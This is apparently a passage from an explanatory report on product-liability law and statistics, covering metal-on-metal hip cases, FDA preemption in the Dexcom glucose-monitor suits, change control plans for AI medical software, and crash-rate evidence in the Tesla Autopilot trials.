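
The claimants first argued that the tendency to shed harmful metal was itself a defect. Mrs Justice Andrews said this would make every metal-on-metal hip defective, however well it performed, and that a normal risk did not become a defect just because somebody had measured how often it caused harm. She agreed with most of Hickinbottom's criticisms of the blood case, but did not object to that court treating it as irrelevant, on those facts, that the infection could not be avoided.

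DePuy's lawyer illustrated the difference between a normal and an abnormal risk with a drug that ordinarily carries a 1 percent risk of stroke. If an undiscoverable interaction with another drug raises the risk to 80 percent, the defect is the interaction, not the ordinary risk, and the maker could still use the development risks defense. Similarly, suppose the scan reader normally misses 2 percent of bleeds, but misses 40 percent of those on images from a new scanner. The patient could call the extra risk on that scanner a defect, and the maker could try to show that nobody could have discovered it.

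The claimants also argued that the Pinnacle had an abnormal risk of failing within ten years. Andrews accepted that such a risk could be a defect if it was materially higher than that of a suitable comparator. The evidence came mainly from the National Joint Registry, which records hip replacements and revisions.

The claimants wanted to compare the metal lining with the plastic and ceramic linings sold in the same Pinnacle range. Andrews refused because those linings were also new, and nobody in 2002 could have known how well they would last. Under the claimants' comparison, even if all the new hips had improved on the old ones, the one that improved least could still have counted as defective. She instead compared the Pinnacle with established hips, and thought the obvious choice was a type fitted without cement, as the Pinnacle was. The court could use later data to assess how the Pinnacle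 had performed, but not to raise the standard that people were entitled to expect in 2002.

This rule would help the maker of a scan-reading program if a better one came out a year later. The Act itself provides that a product is not defective merely because a later one is safer. The natural comparator is whatever would otherwise have read the patient's scan, such as a radiologist or an established program, rather than a rival program launched in the same month.

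DePuy objected that the ten-year follow-up period was arbitrary, because a new hip might do worse than an old one at ten years but better at fifteen. Andrews thought this objection had some merit, but kept the ten-year period because surgeons in 2002 told patients to expect a hip to last about ten years.

Patients also die or drop out of the records before ten years have passed. Statisticians account for this with the *Kaplan-Meier* method, which divides the number of revisions at each point by the number of patients still under observation and then combines the results over time. The method assumes that patients who leave the records had the same risk as those who stay. It does not adjust for age or activity, which mattered because surgeons had often given the metal hips to younger, more active people.

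The claimants never specified how much extra risk would be too much. DePuy suggested that the risk should at least have doubled, as in the American drug cases. Andrews declined to set a threshold and said that the absolute difference can matter more than the ratio. A drug that adds a 5 percent chance of death might well be defective, while a hip with a 5 percent revision rate might not be, even if another hip's rate is only 2.5 percent.

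Andrews defined confidence intervals correctly, but she followed the claimants' own statistician in holding that if two intervals overlap, the difference is not statistically significant. That rule is too strict. Suppose one scan-reading program misses 20 bleeds out of 1,000 and another misses 36. The confidence intervals for their miss rates, 1.3 to 3.1 percent and 2.6 to 4.9 percent, overlap. Yet if the two programs were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur only about 3 percent of the time. A claimant's expert should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates.

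The revision rate is an imperfect measure of how often hips fail, because surgeons do not revise every failed hip and they revise some that have not failed. In 2010, British regulators issued guidance on monitoring metal-on-metal hips, and alarming news reports followed. Some surgeons then began operating sooner. The claimants' own orthopedic expert followed a policy that Andrews summed up as "if in doubt, revise". The extra operations raised the revision rate, which alarmed more patients and surgeons and led to still more operations.

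The claimants' statistician thought it implausible that 42 percent or more of the revisions had no proper medical reason. In their closing submissions, the claimants' lawyers tried to show how much of the difference would remain if such factors had inflated the Pinnacle's figures by half. Andrews refused to rely on that calculation because no expert had presented it or faced questions about it.

She ruled that the claimants had not proved a materially greater risk of early failure. The claimants had the burden of proof, so DePuy won even though it had decided at the last minute not to call its own statisticians. Four of the six people whose cases the court examined individually had not had the harmful reaction.

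Reported errors of a scan reader could be biased in the same way as revisions. After a news story about missed bleeds, hospitals would recheck more old scans and find more misses, even if the software's true miss rate had not changed. Reported errors could also be too low, because a hospital that never rechecks cleared scans will find few misses. Measuring the miss rate properly would require matching cleared scans with the patients' later diagnoses, roughly as the hip registry matches each implant with any later revision.

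### When the statistics are too weak

A case about another metal-on-metal hip reached the UK Supreme Court in 2022. John Hastings received a MITCH-Accolade hip in 2009 and needed revision surgery after three years. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Hastings v Finsbury and Stryker [2022] UKSC 19* (2022), both sides agreed that the revision alone did not prove a defect, because some hip implants of every kind need revision within ten years.

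Hastings had stronger-looking evidence than that. Safety notices from 2012 supported his case when compared with official guidance from 2000, under which the best hips had a revision rate of 10 percent at ten years. The makers accepted that the notices appeared to help him, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. Doctors had also expressed concern about metal-on-metal hips in general.

The makers replied with evidence from Robert Platt, a McGill University professor who studies the effects of medical products on populations. LawTeacher's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another [2022] UKSC 19* summarizes his conclusion that the available data did not reliably show that this hip's revision rate was worse than the relevant benchmarks. The makers attributed the apparently high rate to small samples, a few surgeons with unusual results, differences between patients, and publicity that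 had made surgeons more willing to operate. Hastings did not challenge Platt's evidence.

In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Hastings's claim that his metal-on-metal hip was defective. The notices issued about the hip in 2012 could not settle that question by themselves, because the court could also consider later statistical evidence. Doctors' concerns were mostly about metal-on-metal hips as a class, so they proved little about this model.

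The makers succeeded because Hastings could not reliably show that the hip was worse than the benchmark, and they did not have to prove that it was as good. In the pacemaker case, by contrast, the company itself had identified the fault, and no one seriously disputed that the risk was far above normal.

An injured patient could have the same difficulty with a safety notice about scan-reading software. Suppose her hospital finds that the software missed two of the last 50 bleeds. That 4 percent miss rate is twice the advertised rate, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13.5 percent, so the software may be working as advertised. To find out, she would need records from many more hospitals, which perhaps only the maker has.

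## Clinical accuracy thresholds and immunity from suit in the United States

In the British and EU cases, judges weighed a failure rate along with the other evidence. An American maker can sometimes avoid that weighing if a federal rule already sets how accurate its device must be. The best example is the continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin that estimates a diabetic person's blood sugar every few minutes. In 2024 two federal judges dismissed claims against a monitor's maker over car crashes blamed on the device's readings. Both relied on *preemption*, under which federal law displaces state law, including injury claims, and neither asked how accurate the monitor was.

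### The accuracy rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, and its maker needs premarket approval, a detailed review of the device's safety and effectiveness. Two other routes are easier. A maker can get *510(k) clearance* by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market that did not need premarket approval. If no such device exists, the maker can file a *De Novo* request asking the FDA to put the new device in class I or II. Class II devices may also have to meet *special controls*, extra requirements for that type of device. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, competitors can get 510(k) clearance for equivalent devices, but they must meet the same special controls.

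Dexcom, a California company, filed a De Novo request for its G6 monitor in December 2017, and the FDA granted it the following March. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) later added the special controls to the federal code. The maker has to run a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the results must meet these limits, with blood sugar in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL):

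| Monitor's reading | Distance from the blood value | Lower confidence bound must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 | Within 40% | 99% |
| Any | Within 20% | 87% |

The monitor must also never show less than 70 when the blood value is above 180, or more than 180 when the blood value is below 70.

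The percentages are lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bounds. They are one-sided because the regulator worries only that the monitor is worse than it looked in the study. Wilson's formula gives such a bound with z set to 1.645, rather than the 1.96 used for a two-sided interval. If 880 of 1,000 readings fall within 20 percent of the blood value, the bound is 86.2 percent and the monitor fails, even though 88 percent is above the threshold. It would need 888 such readings to pass. With 8,800 of 10,000 readings, the bound rises to 87.5 percent and the monitor passes. A maker whose monitor's accuracy is only slightly above the threshold therefore needs a large study.

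Multiple readings from one person, like multiple scans from one patient, are not independent. If the 10,000 readings came from 100 people, and each person's sensor was either always or never within 20 percent, the bound would fall to 81.6 percent. The rule does not specify how makers should account for this dependence, so much depends on the FDA's reviewers.

A monitor can meet the accuracy thresholds and still be wrong quite often. The G6 takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. At the 87 percent threshold, about 37 of those could be off by more than 20 percent, and at the 99 percent threshold, about three could be off by more than 40 percent.

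The choice of denominator also matters, because the rule groups results by the monitor's reading rather than the patient's actual blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar is 50 and the monitor shows 110, the rule counts the error among the readings between 70 and 180. Suppose a study includes 100 dangerous lows, and the monitor shows a normal value for 50 of them. Those 50 errors are 0.5 percent of 10,000 readings between 70 and 180, so the monitor could still meet the 99 percent threshold after missing half the dangerous lows. The manufacturer must print the rate of missed alerts on the label, but the rule sets no maximum.

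### How federal law displaces an injury claim

Congress wrote the preemption clause for medical devices in 1976. It forbids states to impose any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one and that relates to safety or effectiveness. An FDA regulation narrows the clause. State law gives way only where the FDA has set specific requirements for the particular device. (Injury claims over motor vehicles come under a different statute.)

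The Supreme Court first applied the clause in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and Medtronic argued that federal law barred her suit. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) process, checking whether it was equivalent to an older model, not whether it was safe. The federal rules on manufacturing and labeling applied to devices in general. The Court let her sue because the FDA had made no decision about the pacemaker's design that a jury could contradict.

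*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's artery. This device had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its design and label in detail, and Medtronic needed permission to change either in ways that affected safety. The Court ruled 8 to 1 that federal law barred the Riegels' claims. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a damages award under state law is itself a state requirement, because it pressures the maker to change the device. He also thought juries were poorly placed to judge a design, since they see the patient it injured but not the patients it helped. Geistfeld's argument for judging a driverless fleet by its whole record rests on a similar concern.

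*Riegel* set out a two-part test:

1. Has the federal government established requirements for this particular device?
2. Would the state claim impose requirements that differ from those or add to them, and that relate to safety or effectiveness?

If the answer to both is yes, federal law bars the claim. A plaintiff can still bring a *parallel claim*, which alleges that the maker broke a state duty that matches a federal one.

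Device makers with premarket approval usually win under this test. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Medical Device* page cites a tally of 729 opinions on the question, the vast majority of which found preemption. *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device makers, describes a March 2026 example involving a cochlear implant. Fluid had allegedly leaked into the implant and short-circuited it, leaving a young child with permanent hearing and speech difficulties.

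The G6 falls between the two Supreme Court cases. It never had premarket approval, but the FDA had written detailed requirements with this monitor in mind.

### Dickson v. Dexcom

Katelyn Dickson, a 29-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, began using the G6 in December 2021 on her doctor's advice. She was pregnant, and the user guide warned pregnant women not to use the monitor because its readings might be inaccurate. Federal records show that Dexcom paid her doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022. In October 2022, pregnant again and with an infant in the car, she ran off the road at 65 mph and hit a concrete culvert. Emergency responders measured her blood sugar at 53, which is severely low. She alleged that the monitor had failed to alert her.

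She sued in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Dexcom first tried to send the case to private arbitration because she had accepted the terms of use in its phone app. Judge James Cain refused because the terms did not disclose that they covered injuries from the monitor itself, which works without the app.

In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.*, decided in July 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, Cain then turned to preemption. On the first part of the test, he held that the special controls were specific requirements for the G6's design and labeling, and that the FDA's decision to allow it onto the market had depended on them. On the second, he noted that Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had broken the FDA's rules or that her monitor was badly made. She argued that the design and label the FDA had accepted were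 inadequate, and her claims would have added to the federal requirements. Cain dismissed the design and warranty claims.

Cain gave Dickson another chance to plead her failure-to-warn claim. She argued that Dexcom could have strengthened the label as it learned more about the risks. Cain was willing to assume that some procedure for this existed, but he required her to identify new information that would have justified a change. In her complaint, she alleged only that reported injuries had risen from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023. Cain said this showed only that reports had increased after the monitor went on sale.

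Dickson's amended complaint relied on two articles by Jan Krouwer, who had analyzed reports of glucose monitor problems in an FDA database. In the second ruling in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* that September, Judge Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found neither article sufficient. One was published after the crash. The other showed that some readings had been grossly wrong, but Krouwer had warned that the number of reports is misleading without the number of uses. Cain dismissed the warning claim permanently and refused to let Dickson seek more evidence from Dexcom.

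He was right that a twelvefold rise in reports means little if twelve times as many people were using the monitor. But Dickson did not know how many sensors Dexcom had sold, so she could not calculate an injury rate without the company's records. She lost her chance to demand those records partly because she had no injury rate.

Tauber, a lawyer who writes from the defense side for the Drug and Device Law blog, thinks Cain should have rejected the warning claim on purely legal grounds. The FDA regulation that lets makers strengthen a label on their own applies only to devices with premarket approval. It also permits such changes without requiring them, so a state law requiring them would add to the federal requirements. Cain left the point open, and a plaintiff with better data might still try the argument in another court.

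Dexcom therefore won without having to prove that the G6 was accurate. The confidence bounds protected the company because the FDA had made them a legal requirement for this type of monitor. If Dexcom had voluntarily run the same study and published the results, they would have been ordinary evidence, and Dickson could have countered them with an expert who proposed a better alarm.

### What a patient can still claim

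A patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal rule, but only within what courts call a "narrow gap". The conduct she sues over must violate federal law, or the preemption clause bars the claim. That violation cannot be her only ground for suing, however, because enforcing the device statute is the government's job. A claim that Dexcom carelessly sold sensors that did not meet the accuracy limits might satisfy both conditions, but a claim that it failed to file a form with the FDA would not.

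One bad reading would not prove a violation, because a monitor can comply with the rule even if it is off by more than 20 percent one time in ten. The patient would have to prove something about the sensors as a group, for example that Dexcom shipped a batch without the checks the rule requires before release. She has the same difficulty as someone trying to prove a fleet unsafe from one crash.

Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* concedes that manufacturing defect claims have historically been the most likely to survive as parallel claims, although it criticizes a 2026 Maryland ruling on the subject. The federal appeals court that covers Maryland has held that a device with premarket approval can depart from its own specifications without violating FDA rules.

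### Other courts

*Dickson* is a trial court's decision, so no other court has to follow it. Tauber called it the first decision to find that the clause preempts claims over a De Novo device. Tauber also acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of lower courts had read *Lohr* to rule out preemption for devices without premarket approval.

A California federal court agreed with Cain a month after his first ruling. *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc* (Hayes, 2024) concerned a teenager who had put on a new G6 sensor one evening in August 2020. According to his father's complaint, the sensor showed falsely high readings the next morning, so he gave himself extra insulin. His Tandem pump kept delivering more. He passed out at the wheel near Cheyenne, Wyoming, and died in the crash.

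Judge William Hayes held that federal law protected Dexcom, whose monitor had allegedly misread the boy's blood sugar. He found that the special controls were specific to glucose monitors and that the FDA had created them in response to Dexcom's request. The father had not answered Dexcom's argument on the second part of the test, so the decision is a weaker precedent on that point. As Yeary (2024) explains, the claims against Tandem failed for a different reason, because the complaint identified a fault in the monitor but none in the pump. Tandem could therefore blame the monitor's misreading. Hayes allowed the father to amend both sets of claims.

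Hayes distinguished three earlier rulings against makers. In 2021, a Georgia federal court declined to find preemption for the G6 because the FDA had not yet added the special controls to the federal code. In *Desch v. Merz* (2023), described in FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process*, a New York federal court found that the special controls for another De Novo device were not specific enough. The third case involved a filter implanted in a vein to catch blood clots. The filter's special controls dealt with risks common to many devices, such as infection. According to FDLI's *In re Bard IVC Filters Product Liability Litigation*, the patient won $1.6 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for failure to warn, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020.

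The Supreme Court has not decided whether a De Novo device can have this protection. *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, an essay in the Northwestern University Law Review, predicts that the Court would deny it because the justices increasingly stick to the text of statutes. The essay also argues that lawsuits make companies pay for the risks they create and catch problems that regulators miss. A more recent decision, *Monsanto v. Durnell* (June 2026), may favor device makers. The case was about pesticide labels, but Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) reports that the opinion relied extensively on *Riegel*. The firm expects to use the opinion in device cases, though the case did not concern the De Novo route.

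State courts may also reach their own conclusions. When Hayes ruled, more than 40 other suits over the G6 were pending in California's state courts, many of them delayed by disputes about arbitration.

### AI devices

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which under *Lohr* does not by itself protect their makers from injury claims. A federal rule specific to that type of device might protect them. Reed Smith's *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption* gives the example of tampons, which also enter the market through 510(k) clearance. An FDA regulation prescribes their warnings about toxic shock syndrome, and courts have held that it displaces state claims about those warnings.

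The same reasoning could apply to AI. If one company's De Novo request leads the FDA to set special controls for a type of software, every later program of that type must meet them. Under *Dickson*, a competitor that entered by 510(k) clearance could claim the same protection as the first company. In 2019, a Utah court had already accepted a similar argument in a case about contact lenses.

The outcome would depend largely on how specific the special controls were. The FDA's rule for software that flags urgent scans requires test results, with confidence intervals for important groups of patients, but sets no minimum accuracy. The maker of the hospital's scan reader could argue that these testing requirements are still specific requirements for its type of software. The injured patient could reply that the FDA had never decided how many missed bleeds were acceptable, so a jury that found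 2 percent too many would not contradict any federal decision. Her argument would be much weaker if the rule required the lower confidence bound for sensitivity to be at least 95 percent. Either way, the hospital would normally remain liable for its own careless use of the software.

Timing could also matter. The FDA took almost four years to put the G6's special controls into the federal code, and FDA (2026) shows a similar delay for the Phagenyx System, a device whose maker filed its De Novo request in April 2022. If an AI company needed codified rules to claim preemption, it might sell many versions of its software before it had them. But the court in Hayes did not seem to require codification before the injury, since the boy died in 2020 and the G6 rule entered the code in 2022.

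### When the product changes after clearance

The rationale for preemption is that the FDA has already examined the product. A 2025 lawsuit over Dexcom's next monitor, the G7, illustrates what may go wrong if the maker changes the product after that review. The plaintiffs are investors, not injured patients. They allege that the company misled them, and no court has found their allegations true.

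Dexcom had advertised that the G7's readings differed from the true blood glucose level by 8.2 percent on average, compared with 8.9 percent for its main competitor. Union Asset Management Holding's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint for Violations of Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that by December 2023 Dexcom had replaced the material in one layer of the sensor with a version it made itself, to save money and keep up production. It also alleges that the new sensors did worse on every measure of accuracy in the company's own tests, and that complaints about accuracy more than tripled. Dexcom allegedly kept quoting the 8.2 percent figure and told the FDA, in an application about smartwatches, that the sensing system had not changed. The FDA sent Dexcom a warning letter, which became public in March 2025.

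Dexcom has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Law360's *DexCom Says Diabetes Tech Issue Isn't Investor Fraud* reports Dexcom's argument that the matter was a "routine disagreement between a medical device company and its regulator". The complaint also says Dexcom told analysts its testing had shown the new material met specifications.

Both sides could be right about the tests. If the share of readings within 20 percent of the blood value fell from 95 to 90 percent, the sensor could still pass the 87 percent threshold, but twice as many readings would be off by more than 20 percent. An injured patient would argue that the FDA had never reviewed the sensor she wore, so *Dickson* should not apply to it. Dexcom would probably answer that the special controls apply to every monitor of this type and that the new sensor met them. The patient's best evidence would be the company's own comparison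 of the two sensors.

AI software raises this problem far more often, because its makers may want to retrain it every few months. Normally a maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices. When the maker first applies, it describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

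A plan for the scan reader might allow retraining on new scans every three months. The maker could release each new version only if the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound for sensitivity was above 95 percent. The software would have to detect the bleed in at least 962 of 1,000 test scans that showed one. Every version in use would have its own test result, and the maker could not use version 3's figures to defend version 5.

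If the plan only required each version's sensitivity to come within one percentage point of the previous version's, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the plan. A fixed minimum avoids that. The maker also needs fresh test scans from time to time, because software repeatedly adjusted to pass the same test may do worse on new patients.

A plan could help either side in a lawsuit. The maker could argue that the FDA had approved specific accuracy requirements for this program, which is more than 510(k) clearance usually involves. Whether courts will treat a plan as a federal requirement under *Riegel* is uncertain. If they do, the patient could still bring a parallel claim by showing that the maker skipped a test or released a version that had failed one. To show this, her lawyers would need the test results for the version that read her scan.

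## Crash rates of Tesla and Waymo vehicles as evidence

No federal rule sets a maximum crash rate for driving software, so a carmaker cannot get an injury suit dismissed the way Dexcom did. To get credit for its safety record, it has to persuade a jury. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, the jury heard about Tesla's crash statistics from a statistician who testified for the plaintiffs.

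### The crash on Card Sound Road

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S in the Florida Keys. He was on the phone trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of the Tahoe to look at the sky, Fortune (2025) reported. The impact pushed the Tahoe into them, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

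McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot imposed on that road, and the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. He settled with the plaintiffs, who continued their suit against Tesla.

In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. She dismissed a manufacturing defect claim, and she dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

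The plaintiffs' experts criticized several features of the design. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them use it on two-lane county roads like this one. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable highways. Tesla's car checked the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass with a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. Although the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, it did not sound an alarm or brake for them.

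The plaintiffs had individual evidence from the car's log, which courts prefer to averages. Autopilot locks drivers out for the rest of a trip if they ignore repeated warnings, and it had locked McGee out 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already been locked out once on the day of the crash. Alan Moore, an engineer, concluded that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash. He relied partly on what he called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom still let the jury hear his opinion and left Tesla to attack its weaknesses in cross-examination. She noted that Tesla had since introduced one-week suspensions itself.

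### Safety claims used against the company that made them

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road, because that danger is obvious. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a reasonable buyer might not find obvious. She rejected Tesla's defense partly because Elon Musk, its chief executive, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and because the company had published favorable crash rates in the Vehicle Safety Report on its website.

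The same claims were relevant to whether the design was defective, because Florida courts can apply the consumer expectations test. That test concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect, so it did not matter whether McGee had seen the claims himself. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 9.1 percent) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. If buyers elsewhere were equally confused, about 70,000 owners in a fleet of a million cars would believe this.

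Musk had also used reliability as an argument against monitoring drivers. Two days before the crash, he said that monitoring made sense for a system no more reliable than a person but added little to one that was dramatically better. That is reasonable for a car that needs no driver, but if a car still needs one, better software can make it more dangerous. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 percent of them. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, with one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 percent. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

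Bloom also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which in Florida car cases require a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. A state appeals court had recently rejected such a claim over a different Autopilot death, calling the system "state-of-the-art". Bloom had more evidence than that court. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had urged Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done so. She added that some of Tesla's public statements had arguably misrepresented the risks.

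### Which other crashes the jury could hear about

Tesla asked Bloom to keep out every crash involving a different version of Autopilot. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, issued two weeks before the trial, she put off the decision and gave the plaintiffs a week to supply eight kinds of information about each crash:

1. the model and year of the car
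2. the date
3. any differences between its Autopilot and McGee's
4. whether Autopilot was on
5. the type of collision
6. the alleged defect
7. a basis for admitting the evidence that did not depend on hearsay
8. anything else that would help her judge whether the crash was substantially similar.

The plaintiffs gave specific details of three earlier crashes, and Bloom admitted those into evidence. One killed Jeremy Banner, whose Model 3 drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway.

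During the trial, Bloom went somewhat further in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). The plaintiffs could mention 18 other crashes, but not describe them, because Tesla's pretrial admissions referred to them. A report by the federal car safety regulator covered 211 frontal crashes, and the plaintiffs could use those that came before McGee's to show that Tesla had notice of a danger. Bloom applied the looser version of the similarity rule here. For notice, it was enough that a similar defect had caused the other crashes, and both Tesla and the regulator had stated that driver inattention was a problem in every version of Autopilot.

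The figure of 211 crashes is a count, not a rate. Katelyn Dickson's claim over her glucose monitor failed partly because she also had only a count, but in this case the regulator had studied the crashes and found a common cause. A company can learn of a danger from many drivers crashing in the same way, even if it hasn't calculated how often such crashes happen.

Tesla's own tests also had to resemble the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the test conditions were too different, and Bloom excluded daylight demonstrations of the car's warning and braking systems but admitted two sets of nighttime tests.

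### Mendel Singer on the Vehicle Safety Report

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. For the first quarter of 2019, just before the crash, it reported one crash per 2.87 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.76 million with it off. It set these rates beside a federal figure of one crash per 436,000 miles for all American vehicles. A reader could easily conclude that a Tesla on Autopilot was more than six times safer than an ordinary car.

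The plaintiffs called Mendel Singer, a statistician at Case Western Reserve University's medical school, to assess these figures. CleanTechnica published notes on his testimony, with transcript page numbers, in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*. The site does not name the person who sent the notes, and the selection of testimony favors the plaintiffs.

Singer objected mainly that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint went off, while the national figure came from police reports and included crashes where none did. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked about a Tesla on Autopilot that hits a toddler without setting off any restraint, and Singer agreed that Tesla would not count it. If an airbag goes off in a third of police-reported crashes, counting crashes the same way for both groups would cut Autopilot's apparent advantage from 6.6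 times to 2.2 times.

He also found that the national figure included buses and heavy trucks, although Tesla said on its website that the figure covered only light vehicles. He knew of no independent study whose authors had seen Tesla's raw data.

In January 2023 Tesla revised four years of crash-rate figures. The rate with Autopilot off went up by about 50 percent, while the rate with it on stayed about the same, according to a Law360 account quoted in Electrek's *Tesla engineer admits Tesla didn’t maintain Autopilot crash records amid trial*. Applied to the figures for early 2019, the revision would raise Autopilot's advantage over manual driving in the same cars from 1.6 times to 2.4 times. Singer asked why Tesla had not noticed for four years that its miles with and without Autopilot did not add up to the total, but he did not show that the new figures were wrong.

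On cross-examination, Tesla's lawyer pointed out that Singer had written no peer-reviewed articles on automotive risk and did not specialize in the industry. Singer answered that he used the same techniques in health research, according to The Deep Dive's *Ex-Engineer Says Tesla Invented Crash Data for Autopilot*. That is a good answer for the errors he identified, since comparing rates in any field requires matching definitions and correct totals. However, an expert on car crashes might have been better able to judge how much the errors mattered.

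Tesla's comparison is also weak because people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose a Tesla crashes once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles in town, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles but only 40 percent of other miles are on highways, the company will record one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.4 million with it off, which would make Autopilot seem more than twice as safe.

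The jury also saw a recorded deposition of Akshay Phatak, a Tesla software engineer. He said that before March 2018 the company kept no record of crashes per mile with Autopilot on. Musk had claimed in October 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. If Tesla had offered a clean safety history from that period in its own defense, it would have faced the same difficulty as Beloit did with its paper mill machine.

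### The verdict and what followed

On August 1, 2025, the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages. The two sides had agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla said this meant three times its own share, which would reduce its total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs said it meant three times the full $129 million, which would leave the punitive award uncut and Tesla owing about $243 million.

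In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal. The appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, so the award could still change.

Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much Singer's testimony affected the verdict. Koopman and a specialist in vehicle data discussed the verdict in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Both stressed that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored them poorly. They thought Tesla's aggressive marketing and safety claims might have angered the jury, though Koopman had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts.

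### Why Tesla won the Micah Lee case

Two years earlier, Tesla had won the first American trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a California freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were seriously injured. Nayak (2023) reports in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit* that they sought $400 million. Their lawyer argued that a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot turn the wheel sharply. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking, that there was no evidence Autopilot was on, and that only a person could have turned the wheel that far.

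Tesla's final expert supported that last point with driving tests. He repeatedly tried and failed to make the system steer beyond its limits on angle and speed of turning, according to Daily Journal's *Human steering caused deadly crash, Tesla expert says* (2023). The jury decided for Tesla by nine votes to three.

At the trial, Tesla called Kristin Lennox, a statistical scientist, and the plaintiffs' lawyer questioned her sharply about her research methods (Daily Journal, *Plaintiffs’ attorney grills Tesla expert over research methods*, 2023). After the verdict, Tesla's lead lawyer said the evidence had also shown that Autopilot makes roads safer (Daily Journal, *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation’s 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial*, 2023). But the jury had to decide who or what turned the steering wheel in this one crash, and a crash rate is weak evidence about that, as in the earlier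 example of the swerving car.

The plaintiffs in the two cases alleged different faults in the car. Lee's passengers said that Autopilot had malfunctioned but could not prove it. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could accept that the car had mostly behaved as Tesla intended, because they objected to the intended behavior itself. A company's statistics and publicity are much more relevant to that kind of claim.

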